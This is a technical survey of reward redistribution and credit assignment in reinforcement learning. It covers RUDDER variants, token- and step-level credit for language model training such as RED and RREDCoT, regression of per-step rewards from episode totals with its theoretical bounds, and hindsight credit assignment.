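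In Hero, however, RUDDER lowered the final score from 32,383 to 15,068, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute to spurious rewards. In Double Dunk it lowered the score from $-0.3$ to $-5.1$ because of explaining away. The remedy for explaining away is only partial in Atari games because the network takes the current frame as input as well as the change from the previous one. In Q*bert the LSTM overfitted to the first levels. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that RUDDER may not be worth using when rewards are not delayed, because training the LSTM takes extra time.

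### Learning from a few demonstrations

RUDDER can learn what leads to success only if it has successful episodes to learn from. In a task such as mining a diamond in Minecraft, an exploring agent may practically never succeed. People can demonstrate the task, but usually only a few times, and RUDDER's LSTM needs many examples.

Align-RUDDER, by Patil and colleagues, replaces the LSTM with sequence alignment, which biologists use to find stretches that related proteins share. It first groups changes of state into a small number of event types, ideally no more than about 20, so that each demonstration becomes a sequence of events. It then lines up the demonstrations so that matching events share a position. A match on an event with frequency $p_i$ scores $1/p_i$, so rare events count for more. The alignment produces a profile of the strategy the demonstrations share. As a new episode unfolds,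 the reward for each step is the change in how well the episode so far fits the profile, scaled to match the demonstrations' average return. Align-RUDDER keeps RUDDER's final correction.

On a simple task with a key and a chest, Patil and colleagues trained the alignment model and the LSTM on 2, 5 or 10 episodes and checked how often the important steps received more than the average reward. They did so 96% of the time with alignment and 46% with the LSTM. On two grid worlds, Align-RUDDER also needed significantly fewer episodes than every competitor when it had ten or fewer demonstrations.

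In Minecraft, Align-RUDDER used a reward only for obtaining the diamond and aligned the ten shortest successful human demonstrations. Peaks in the redistributed reward divided the task into 31 sub-tasks, and a separate agent learned each one, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The system obtained a diamond in 0.1% of attempts, which requires a success rate of about 80% on each sub-task. Much of this success came from imitation and the division into sub-tasks, so the result is better evidence that alignment finds useful sub-goals than that redistribution alone can solve the task.

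The method assumes that the demonstrations share a strategy. If they have no events in common, there is nothing to align and the reward stays in the final correction. An agent that discovers a different route to the diamond also receives most of its reward at the end, because its steps fit the profile badly.

Other architectures can do the same thing. Patil and colleagues mention a 2021 version by Widrich and colleagues that uses modern Hopfield networks, which retrieve stored patterns similar to the current input. Ferret and colleagues trained a network to predict the sign of the reward using attention, which weights the parts of a sequence by their relevance to the prediction. They then used these weights to shape rewards in new tasks.

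### Reusing a language model's reward model

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which already includes a return predictor. They train this predictor, called the *reward model*, on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model gives one score to a complete answer, and two methods use its internals to divide that score among the tokens.

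*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model's attention to divide the reward among tokens. Token $t$ receives $\alpha_t r$, where $r$ is the final score and $\alpha_t$ is the weight that the model's last layer places on that token when computing $r$. The reward model already computes these weights when it scores the answer, so the method adds almost no computation.

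Chan and colleagues argue that this is a form of potential-based shaping, with a potential equal to the share of the score already distributed. But that share depends on the finished answer, so it is a property of the current state only if the model always completes a given opening in the same way. A simpler argument is that the attention weights add up to 1, so the token rewards add up to the original score and the redistribution is conserving.

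On film reviews, where the aim was positive sentiment, the method's average reward during training was 8.32, compared with 7.21 for the usual single reward, and the model reached the standard method's best score in fewer than half the steps. On summaries, the difference was small, 9.18 compared with 9.03. In dialogue, an automatic judge preferred the new model's answers 69% of the time.

Attention weights are never negative, so if an answer gets a good score despite containing a false sentence, every token in that sentence gets a positive reward. *SCAR* (2025) dismisses attention as a heuristic proxy for importance and proposes Shapley values instead. The Shapley value of a piece of text is the average amount it adds to the score across different combinations of the other pieces.

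Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply RUDDER's prediction differences directly. They run the reward model's existing output layer after every token, as though the answer ended there, and each token earns the change in the score:

$$\tilde{r}_t = \mathcal{R}(x, y_{\le t}) - \mathcal{R}(x, y_{\le t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{\le t}$ is the answer up to token $t$. Zhang's survey describes RED as training a small linear probe on the reward model's hidden states, but Li and colleagues train nothing extra and leave the reward model as it is.

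Suppose the prompt asks whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The reward model might score the prompt alone at 0.1, the prompt plus "Yes" at 0.6, and the full answer at 0.8. "Yes" then receives 0.5 and the other tokens share 0.2. The total is 0.7, not 0.8, because the prompt's own score is subtracted. This doesn't affect which answer is best, since the same amount is subtracted for every answer to a given prompt.

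RUDDER trains its LSTM to predict the return from every prefix, whereas RED uses a reward model trained only on complete answers. That training does not ensure that the model's score for a partial answer predicts the final score well.

RED still worked well in practice. On a question-answering dataset with the LLaMA-7B model, the average reward was 1.46 with PPO, $-0.43$ with PPO plus attention-based credit, and 3.48 with PPO plus RED. GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred RED's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning 59.5% of the time, against 33.5% for plain PPO. On summaries with the same model, the average reward barely changed, from 0.218 to 0.222. The poor result for attention-based credit is a useful check on Chan and colleagues' findings, although it comes from a paper proposing a competing method.

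RED can also reinforce unwanted behavior. In a task with separate scores for helpfulness and harm, Li and colleagues combined RED with a policy-gradient method simpler than PPO. The helpfulness score rose from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of safe answers fell from 44% to 37%. With PPO, RED generally increased the share of safe answers.

Li and colleagues also added random noise to each token's reward, as large as the natural variation within an answer, and subtracted the total noise from the last token's reward. Training with these noisy rewards still worked better than training with a single final reward. This supports their claim that redistribution tolerates errors, but it also means that a better score is weak evidence that the token rewards are accurate.

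### RREDCoT and long chains of reasoning

Li and colleagues acknowledge that token-level credit is poorly suited to mathematics and programming, where the natural unit is a step of reasoning. *RREDCoT*, released in June 2026 by Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, including RUDDER co-author Sepp Hochreiter, adapts RUDDER to this setting. It uses the language model itself, rather than a separate predictor, to estimate how close each step has brought the model to the solution.

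RREDCoT first splits the reasoning at simple markers such as line breaks, then repeatedly merges the neighbouring segments with the lowest combined uncertainty until a set number remain, such as 40. This combines two approaches that have drawbacks on their own. Splitting at words such as "Wait" reflects how people think reasoning is organised, which may not suit the model. Splitting wherever the model is uncertain about the next token can create a boundary where the model may only be choosing between synonyms.

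Exact redistribution requires the model's chance of success at every segment boundary. The direct way to estimate this is to let the model finish the problem many times from each boundary and count the correct answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues did this for 30 competition problems with up to 40 segments each, which took 100 GPU-hours.

RREDCoT avoids generating any new text. Let $y^\star$ be a known correct answer, $u^\star$ a written reference solution, and $u_{1:t}$ the first $t$ segments of the model's reasoning. The method computes the probability that the model would give $y^\star$ if it stopped thinking there, and the probability that it would continue with $u^\star$. Each segment's share of the credit is proportional to

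$$\big[p(y^\star \mid x, u_{1:t}) - p(y^\star \mid x, u_{1:t-1})\big] + \big[p(u^\star \mid x, u_{1:t}) - p(u^\star \mid x, u_{1:t-1})\big].$$

The first bracket measures progress towards the answer, and the second is a proxy for the value of continuing to think. The model only has to read the reference text, which is much faster than writing new solutions.

The weakness is in the second bracket. The estimate counts only the reference solutions, so it misses every other way of succeeding. With $N$ reference solutions, the bias is approximately

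$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(y,u)\ \text{not in the references}} p(y, u \mid x)\,\zeta(y),$$

where $\zeta(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bias is never positive, so the method underestimates the model's chances.

This underestimate can change from step to step, so it may not cancel in the differences as a constant one would. Suppose the model is equally likely to solve a problem by algebra or by geometry, both methods always work, and the only reference solution uses algebra. The true chance of success is 1 throughout. In simplified numbers, the estimate starts at 0.5 and drops to 0 when the model commits to geometry, so a good step is penalized by 0.5. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could be "nonsensical" when a problem has several very different good solutions.

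They expect such cases to be rare, partly because problems in mathematics datasets have a unique answer. This is a good defence of the first bracket, which depends only on the answer, but a weak one of the second, because a problem with one answer can have many proofs. More reference solutions would reduce the bias, if someone can supply them.

Ielanskyi and colleagues compared RREDCoT's credit with compute-intensive estimates from repeated completions. RREDCoT matched these estimates better than two methods that use only the generated text, one based on gradients and the other on the effect of leaving a segment out. Those two methods mostly agreed with each other. The researchers suspect that attention weights would have the same problem, because methods that don't use the correct answer can show what shaped the text but not what made it right.

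The main training experiment ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through 500 steps of either ordinary GRPO or RREDCoT. The scores are the fraction of correct answers over eight attempts per problem.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.692 | 0.850 | 0.908 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.429 | 0.600 | 0.583 |
| AIME 2026 | 0.267 | 0.442 | 0.475 |
| Minerva | 0.906 | 0.915 | 0.935 |
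| MATH-500 | 0.781 | 0.804 | 0.823 |

RREDCoT is ahead on four of the five tests, but the margins are modest. Each AIME competition has 30 problems, and RREDCoT's lead in 2024 comes to 14 correct answers out of 240, while GRPO's lead in 2025 comes to 4. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of redistribution, because the two runs used different learning rates. GRPO's was twice as high because it did worse at the lower rate, so each method had a setting that suited it. RREDCoT also needed 1.5 to 2 times as much computation, and Ielanskyi and colleagues don't report what GRPO would have achieved with the same budget.

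This experiment also does not fully match the theory, which requires the segment weights to add up to 1 so that the return stays unchanged. Ielanskyi and colleagues divided the weights by the sum of their absolute values, which gives a total of 1 only if no segment has a negative weight. For example, the absolute values of 0.6, 0.2 and $-0.2$ add up to 1, but the weights themselves add up to 0.6.

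A second experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and replaced the reference answer with the model's own. This time the weights were all positive and added up to 1. Compared with published models trained by GRPO, RREDCoT scored higher on three tests and lower on two, with its largest gain on AMC 2023, from 0.725 to 0.800. The scores are for the best of two saved versions for RREDCoT and the best of three for GRPO. Using the model's own answers removes the need for a reference solution, but only on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

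## The view that per-step rewards can be learned from episode totals

RUDDER predicts the return from the whole history of an episode, so its reward for a step can depend on what came before. A simpler approach assumes that each step has its own reward and that the environment reports only their sum at the end. For example, a passenger can rate a whole trip in a self-driving car but is unlikely to agree to score every turn of the wheel. Each rating gives one equation with many unknowns, the rewards for the individual steps, and a regression over enough trips can solve for them.

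### Fitting rewards to totals

Let $\hat r_\theta(s,a)$ be a model that gives a reward to each state and action, and let $G(\tau)$ be the return of episode $\tau$. Least-squares return decomposition chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\big(G(\tau) - \textstyle\sum_t \hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big)^2\Big].$$

The agent then trains on $\hat r_\theta$, the proxy reward, in place of the environment's own reward.

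Suppose the agent in the Key-to-Door task receives only its final score, and only steps that collect an apple or open the door can add to that score.

| Episode | Apples collected | Doors opened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Episode 2 shows that an apple is worth 1. Episode 1 then shows that the door is worth 5, and episode 3 is consistent with both values. If chance had raised episode 3's total to 8, no pair of values would fit all three episodes, and least squares would give 0.99 for an apple and 5.52 for the door. The fitted rewards would then add up to about 8.5 in episode 1 and 7.5 in episode 3, although the actual total was 8 in both. The method is therefore not a conserving redistribution, and it has no final correction like RUDDER's to make up the difference.

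The regression assigns the 5 points to the door, where the environment gave them, and not to the key. This is a more modest aim than RUDDER's, because it removes the delay in reporting the reward but leaves the learning algorithm to handle the delay between picking up the key and being rewarded at the door.

The totals may also fail to determine the split. Suppose there are no apples, the agent always opens the door after taking the key, and the model may reward either step. Every successful episode contains one step of each kind and has a total of 5, so the only constraint is

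$$r_{\text{key}} + r_{\text{door}} = 5.$$

The true rewards, 0 for taking the key and 5 for opening the door, add up to the observed total of 5, but so do 5 and 0, or 100 and $-95$. These pairs give the same total whenever the agent takes the key and opens the door. But if walking away earns nothing, taking the key and walking away is worth 0 under the true rewards and 100 under the last pair, so an agent trained on the last pair would learn to walk away. A single episode in which it did so, for a total of 0, would be enough to identify the true rewards.

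The regression generally has no unique solution if some kind of step always occurs in a fixed combination with others. A unique solution is harder to get with long episodes, because an episode of 1,000 steps provides 1,000 states and actions but only one total.

### Randomized return decomposition

Long episodes are also expensive to fit, since computing the loss for a single total means running the model on every step. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, avoid this by estimating the sum from a random sample. They draw a set $I$ of $K$ steps from an episode of $T$ steps, add up the model's rewards for those steps and multiply by $T/K$:

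$$\mathcal{L}_K(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau, I}\Big[\big(G(\tau) - \tfrac{T}{K}\textstyle\sum_{t\in I} \hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big)^2\Big].$$

With the usual setting of $K = 64$ and episodes of 1,000 steps, the model processes about a sixteenth of the steps for each episode total. For the Atari game Pong, where some episodes exceed 20,000 steps, $K$ is only 32.

The estimate of the sum is correct on average, but squaring the error adds its variance to the loss. Ren and colleagues proved that

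$$\mathcal{L}_K(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\,T^2 \cdot \text{Var}_t[\hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)] \cdot \tfrac{1}{K}\Big(1 - \tfrac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\text{Var}_t$ is the variance of the model's rewards within one episode. Sampling therefore penalises uneven rewards. The penalty disappears when $K = T$ and is largest at $K = 1$, where the method reduces to uniform redistribution, which gives every step an equal share of the return.

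When several sets of per-step rewards fit the totals, the penalty determines which one is learned. Suppose the key and door form a two-step episode with a total of 5, and the method samples one step at a time and doubles its predicted reward to estimate the total. If the model gives each step 2.5, the estimate is always 5 and the loss is 0. If it gives 5 to one step and 0 to the other, the estimate is 10 or 0, and the loss is 25 either way. The penalty therefore favors the even split, which at least rules out extreme answers such as 100 and $-95$.

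An even split can still be badly wrong. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and a single step earns all 5 points. With $K = 64$, the true rewards have a loss of about 366, because the method usually leaves that step out of its sample and multiplies the step's reward by almost 16 when it includes it. A model that predicted no reward would have a loss of only 25. Training therefore favors a model that assigns 0.005 to every step over one that assigns 5 to the step that earned it.

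Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using standard locomotion tasks of up to 1,000 steps. The agent saw only the sum of the usual rewards at the end of each episode. Across 30 runs per task, their method generally learned faster and ended with better policies than RUDDER, uniform redistribution and two methods that learn auxiliary rewards. They report these results as learning curves without final scores, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

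They also tried a version that subtracts an estimate of the variance penalty. It did worse on most tasks, so the penalty, a side effect of reducing computation, was itself useful. Among values of $K$ from 1 to 128, fairly large ones generally worked better, but raising $K$ above 64 clearly helped only in HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early. On four Atari games, with five runs each, the method beat every competitor on three and lost to uniform redistribution on the fourth, RoadRunner.

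The MuJoCo tasks suit the method well. Ren and colleagues constructed each episode total by summing per-step rewards. The robots' goal is to run in a fixed direction, so most steps contribute to the total and a preference for smooth rewards does little harm. The learned rewards correlated strongly with the distance the robot moved at each step. This is good evidence that regression can recover a hidden dense reward, but not that it can find one decisive step among hundreds of irrelevant ones.

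### Uncertainty, causal structure and smaller totals

Least squares gives each step a single number. Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, instead give it a probability distribution, usually a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. To train the model on step $i$, they draw random rewards for all the other steps and subtract them from the episode's total. What remains, $\tilde r_i$, is an estimate of the reward for step $i$, and the loss is

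$$\ell_i = \log \sigma_i + \frac{(\tilde r_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

A large error adds less to the loss if the model predicted high uncertainty for that step, but the $\log \sigma_i$ term penalizes predicting high uncertainty for every step. The loss is lowest when $\sigma_i$ equals the size of the error. If every $\sigma_i$ is 1 and the other rewards have no random noise, the method reduces to least squares. Xiao and Jiao also derive a version with a skewed distribution for steps that usually have moderate rewards and occasionally extreme ones.

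On six simulated control tasks, the normal version learned faster than randomized return decomposition and reached higher returns on most of them. Xiao and Jiao attribute the gain to dependence between steps. In Hopper, for example, the correlation between one reward and the next is 0.92. But consecutive rewards can be correlated even if each depends only on the current state and action, because a robot's speed changes little from one step to the next.

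Their model doesn't represent much dependence between steps either, since each mean depends only on its own step and the noise is independent. They also left out Pusher and Reacher, where the correlation is close to zero and their explanation predicts little or no advantage. A simpler possible explanation is that the method benefits from using every step of an episode, which gives up the efficiency of sampling.

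A Gaussian process can represent dependence directly by treating the rewards of all steps as jointly normal, with higher covariance between more similar steps. The variance of an episode's total is then the sum of all these covariances, and evidence about one step also changes the estimates for similar steps. This helps when similar states should have similar rewards, but it can underestimate a sharp difference, such as that between reaching the door with the key and reaching it without.

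Generative return decomposition uses a causal graph to restrict the possible per-step rewards. It divides states and actions into components, such as the agent's position and whether it holds the key, and learns which components affect the hidden reward and which affect the next state, so the reward model can ignore the irrelevant ones. With enough data, the graph and the rewards are identifiable if the agent observes the full state, the return is a sum of Markov rewards, and the graph accounts for exactly the statistical independences in the data. The last condition includes the faithfulness assumption, which fails when one event always accompanies another, so this method also has trouble when an agent always opens the door after taking the key.

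Another option is to collect more totals from each episode. With *bagged rewards*, the environment gives one total for each group of several steps, called a bag. Dividing a 1,000-step episode into bags of 50 gives the regression 20 equations instead of one. If the key and the door fall into different bags, the regression can use their totals of 0 and 5 to divide the reward between them, even if the agent never walks away. Bags are a compromise between scoring every step and scoring only the outcome, and they help most when their boundaries separate events that otherwise occur together.

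### How much an agent can learn from totals

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) gave the regression approach its theoretical basis. It assumes a finite number of states, $S$, and actions, $A$, and episodes of $H$ steps. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and its average depends only on the state and action. The agent sees every state it visits and action it takes, but only the sum of its rewards in each episode.

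Let $d_\pi$ be the list of how often policy $\pi$ is expected to take each action in each state, and let $r$ be the list of corresponding average rewards. The expected return is then $d_\pi^{\top} r$. Choosing a policy amounts to choosing $d_\pi$ and receiving a noisy version of this product. The problem is therefore a *linear bandit*, a well-studied type of problem in which the expected reward is a linear function of the choice.

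The agent also has to explore, because the totals may leave some rewards undetermined. Efroni and colleagues use Thompson sampling, which adds random noise to the fitted rewards and then acts as though the result were true. The noise is largest for the combinations of rewards that the data constrain least. In the key example, the sum of the two rewards is known but the difference is not. Eventually the noise makes the estimated reward positive for the key and negative for the door, so the agent takes the key and walks away. It then receives a total of 0, which corrects its estimate of the key's reward.

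They measure performance by *regret*, the expected return the agent loses over $K$ episodes compared with an optimal policy. In every case below, regret grows with $\sqrt{K}$, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and the last row assumes $SA \ge H$.

| What the agent sees | Does it know the transitions? | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
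| Every reward | No | $H\sqrt{SAK}$ |
| Totals only, with an impractically slow algorithm | Yes | $SAH\sqrt{K}$ |
| Totals only, with Thompson sampling | Yes | $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt{K}$ |
| Totals only, with Thompson sampling | No | $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$ |

So step labels are not necessary in this setting, but the guarantee without them is much weaker. With 20 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, the bound in the last row is about 2,500 times the one for an agent that sees every reward. Since the average loss falls only with the square root of the number of episodes, matching that agent's guarantee would take about 6.4 million times as many episodes. The number actually needed may be far lower, because these are upper bounds and Efroni and colleagues leave open whether tighter ones exist.

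Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, weaken the feedback further, to a single label of success or failure. They assume that the agent can compute a list of features $\phi(\tau)$ for each episode, and that the probability of success is

$$P(\text{success} \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w^{\top}\phi(\tau)}},$$

with unknown weights $w$. This probability need not be a sum of per-step rewards, even when the features are sums. Raising the score $w^{\top}\phi(\tau)$ by 1 adds 23 percentage points to the chance of success if the score starts at 0, but only about 1 point if it starts at 4. The value of a step thus depends on how well the episode has gone so far, and the best policy may need to remember its history.

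Chatterji and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The regret bound can also grow exponentially with the size of the weights, because a success-or-failure label carries little information when either outcome is almost certain. The algorithm may be too slow in practice, since it has to search over policies that depend on the whole history.

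A faster version has regret that grows with the two-thirds power of the number of episodes. It requires that the features add up over steps, that features of different steps don't overlap, and that some policy can explore every direction in feature space. Pass-or-fail labels can therefore be enough without step labels, provided someone has already chosen features that capture what makes an episode succeed.

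### Whether step labels are worth their cost

These results concern an agent that explores for itself. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider learning from a fixed set of $n$ episodes that one policy has already collected. They fit per-step rewards to the totals by least squares, use them to fill in the missing rewards, and hand the data to any algorithm designed for step rewards. If $J(\pi)$ is the true expected return of a policy and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its return under the fitted rewards, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

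$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the current state and action and belongs to a known set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidates. The crucial quantity is the *state-action concentrability* $C$, the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state to how often the policy that collected the data did.

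Earlier analyses often compared the probabilities of whole episodes, which can give a number far larger than $C$. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, and the state records only the step number. The data come from tossing a coin at every step, and the policy of interest always picks the first action. It picks that action twice as often as the coin does, so $C = 2$. But the coin produces the policy's whole sequence only once in about a million episodes, so comparing whole episodes gives a ratio of about a million. Under the new theorem, the data requirement depends on $C$ rather than on this ratio.

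This is surprising because a model can predict totals accurately while making large errors on single steps that cancel out. Jia and colleagues show why such errors are limited. Suppose two routes lead to the same state and the model has accumulated very different errors along them. The same continuations can follow either route, so the model's errors on those continuations can't cancel both accumulated errors. The accumulated error at any state that appears often in the data must therefore be nearly the same whichever route the agent took.

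An error that depends only on the state is harmless, for the same reason that potential-based shaping is. In the key example, suppose the model also assigns a reward to walking away, and some episodes include that action. Rewards of 5 for the key, 0 for opening the door and $-5$ for walking away then fit the totals as well as the true rewards do, and give every policy the same return as the true rewards do. They are also the rewards RUDDER would ideally assign to an agent that always opens the door. The totals determine each policy's return but not whether the credit belongs at the key or at the door.

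Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcome labels is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, $H$. But to keep the error bound constant, the number of episodes must grow in proportion to $H^3$, so ten times as many steps require 1,000 times as many episodes.

The result is also weaker for language models than its motivation suggests. When each token is an action and the state is all the text so far, only one sequence of actions leads to any given state. In the coin example, recording every earlier choice in the state would raise $C$ from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this loss of advantage in their analysis of direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on comparisons between answers. Step labels have the same problem, because in the worst case learning from them also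 requires data in proportion to $C$. The two kinds of label remain comparable in theory, but the theorem no longer guarantees that either works with a realistic amount of data.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the question to agents that collect their own data. They use a related measure, *coverability*, which is low when a single dataset could cover what every candidate policy does. If coverability is low and the learner's models can represent the rewards and values it needs, then under the best comparable bounds, learning from totals takes at most about $H$ times as many episodes as learning from step rewards.

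Without low coverability, the gap between learning from step rewards and learning from their total can be exponential. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step task with known transitions, whose rewards follow a simple formula with $d$ unknown parameters. An agent that sees both rewards can find a nearly optimal policy in a number of episodes that grows roughly with $d^2$, while one that sees only their sum needs a number that grows exponentially with $d$. Seeing each reward lets the agent exploit the simple formula, which it may not be able to do from the sum.

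Language models can cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so they have to rely on regularities that carry over from one text to another. Results for well-covered tasks are therefore a weak argument against step labels for language models. The exponential gap isn't a strong argument for step labels either, since nothing shows that language tasks resemble the constructed task.

Chen and colleagues also identify a risk in the usual practice of fitting a reward model and then exploring with it. An error in the model can keep the agent away from the episodes that would reveal the error, and in the worst case the agent never recovers. Their algorithm instead considers all the combinations of rewards and values that fit the data reasonably well and favours those that predict the highest return, which leads the agent to test possibilities it has not yet ruled out. The search generally takes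 too much computation for large models, but Chen and colleagues found a simpler version for tasks without random transitions.

A learner that can restart an episode from any step can score that step without human labels by finishing the episode from there many times and averaging the outcomes. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy are safe to use as rewards, but that its Q-values are not.

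Using Q-values as per-step rewards can teach an agent the wrong plan, because they count the expected final reward again at every step. Suppose an agent first goes left or right. Going left leads to a reward of 0.8 whatever it does next, while going right leads to a choice between 1 and 0, so the best plan is to go right and take the 1. For a policy that makes every choice at random, the first step's Q-values are 0.8 for left and 0.5 for right. The second step adds 0.8 on the left, or 1 on the right if the agent chooses well. The totals are 1.6 for left and 1.5 for right, so an agent trained on these Q-values goes left.

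The random policy's expected return at the start is 0.65, so the advantages are $+0.15$ for going left and $-0.15$ for going right. The second step adds nothing on the left and $+0.5$ on the right, for totals of 0.15 and 0.35. The total for going right is 0.2 higher, which equals the true difference between the two plans. Jia and colleagues point out that training language models on approximate Q-values is nevertheless common.

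## The view that the reward should stay put and past actions be reweighted in hindsight

RUDDER and the regression methods train the agent on new rewards, whereas hindsight methods keep the original rewards and reweight the actions that came before them. The weights come from a model that estimates which action the agent chose, given the outcome that followed.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, introduced this approach to fix two faults in standard methods. First, techniques such as eligibility traces give more credit to recent actions, whether or not those actions mattered. Second, an agent that averages returns learns about an action only from episodes in which it took that action, so it learns little about good actions it rarely tries.

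### Hindsight distributions

The *state-conditional hindsight distribution* is the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it was in state $s'$ after $k$ steps:

$$h_k(a \mid s, s') = P(A_0 = a \mid S_0 = s, S_k = s').$$

Bayes' rule relates this probability to the policy:

$$\frac{h_k(a \mid s, s')}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(S_k = s' \mid S_0 = s, A_0 = a)}{P(S_k = s' \mid S_0 = s)}.$$

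The right-hand side compares the chance of reaching $s'$ after taking $a$ with the chance of reaching it under the policy as a whole. The ratio is 1 if the action makes no difference, above 1 if it helps and below 1 if it hinders. Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that weighting each later reward by this ratio gives the ordinary Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid s, S_k)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, R_k\right],$$

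where $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward and $R_k$ is the reward $k$ steps later. Subtracting the value of the state gives the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = r(s,a) - r^\pi(s) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{k \ge 1} \left(\frac{h_k(a \mid s, S_k)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\right)\gamma^k R_k\right],$$

where $r^\pi(s)$ is the average immediate reward under the policy. Both expectations cover all episodes from $s$, whatever the agent did first, so a single episode can update the estimates for every action.

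In the small Key-to-Door example, suppose the hindsight model is conditioned on the reward the agent received. If the agent received 5 at the door, the probability that it took the key rises from 0.5 to 1, so the ratio is 2. The agent receives this reward in $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ of all episodes, an average of 2 per episode. Multiplying by the ratio gives 4, the door's contribution to the Q-value of taking the key. Leaving the key has a ratio of 0, so it gets no credit from the door.

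An apple gives no information about the key, so its ratio is 1 for both actions. The apples add $m$ to both Q-values and cancel in the advantages, which are correctly $+2$ and $-2$.

REINFORCE pushed the log-odds of taking the key by $+4$ after the misleading episode with the key and three apples, and by $-4.5$ after the misleading one with nine apples and no key. A hindsight update multiplies each action's estimated Q-value by the gradient of that action's probability, which is $+0.25$ for taking the key and $-0.25$ for leaving it, then adds the two results. The apples cancel in both episodes, and the door contributes $0.25 \times 2 \times 5 = 2.5$ in the first, so the pushes are $+2.5$ and 0. Averaged over many episodes, the push is $+1$ with either method.

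The agent has to learn the hindsight distribution, which it can do by training an ordinary classifier to predict which action it took, given a state and a later outcome. This can be much easier than predicting future states, because there are usually far fewer actions than states. The agent uses the classifier only to assign credit, not to choose actions. If the classifier's probabilities are exact, the expected update is the true policy gradient, but errors in them can bias the update.

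### Conditioning on the return

Harutyunyan and colleagues also proposed a simpler version that conditions on the return $Z$ of the whole episode. If $h_z(a \mid s, Z)$ is the probability that the agent took $a$ given that return, then

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h_z(a \mid s, Z)}\right) Z \;\middle|\; s, a\right].$$

The classifier now needs only one number from the future, and the agent doesn't have to learn a value function. Unlike the state version, this version updates only the action the agent took.

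The formula requires every return that can occur from a state to be possible after the action being evaluated. The key example without apples fails this condition because the agent can't get 5 after leaving the key. For taking the key, the formula correctly gives $0.8 \times (1 - 0.5) \times 5 = 2$. For leaving it, the return is always 0, so the estimated advantage is 0 when the true one is $-2$. The average push towards the key is then half as large as it should be. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues report in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that the return version is biased in many relevant environments, even with exact hindsight probabilities.

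### The first tests

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared both versions with a standard actor-critic method, which trains a policy alongside a value estimate. They used three small tasks and averaged 100 runs of each.

In the first task, the agent moves along a chain and can jump straight to the goal from any state. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The state version learned faster than the actor-critic to take the shortcut. Its estimates were especially helpful when the policy rarely took the shortcut, because the method could also learn about the shortcut from episodes that reached the goal the long way.

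The second task has one important choice, at the start, that determines whether the agent ends in a rewarding or a penalising state. All the states in between look the same. An actor-critic that updated from three-step returns could not learn the task, because its value estimate for the identical-looking states averaged the good and bad outcomes. Using full returns solved this problem until the researchers added random rewards along the way. The state version handled this noise best. The return version did about as well as the actor-critic, because the noise was part of the return it conditioned on.

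In the third task, the agent chooses once between two actions that usually lead to different states with overlapping random rewards. Both versions beat the actor-critic when the agent could see which state it had reached, but only the return version still helped when it couldn't. The benefit therefore depends heavily on what the method conditions on, and most later work on hindsight credit assignment tries to improve that choice.

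### Baselines that account for luck

In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard and colleagues keep the ordinary return but subtract a baseline that uses information from the future to account for how lucky the episode was.

They give the example of Alice, who is learning football and plays badly, but wins because her new teammate Megan is excellent. If a win counts as $+1$ and a loss as $-1$, an ordinary baseline for two evenly matched teams is 0, so the win reinforces everything Alice did. After the game, Alice knows how good Megan is. A baseline that includes this knowledge is close to $+1$, so Alice's mistakes get almost no credit.

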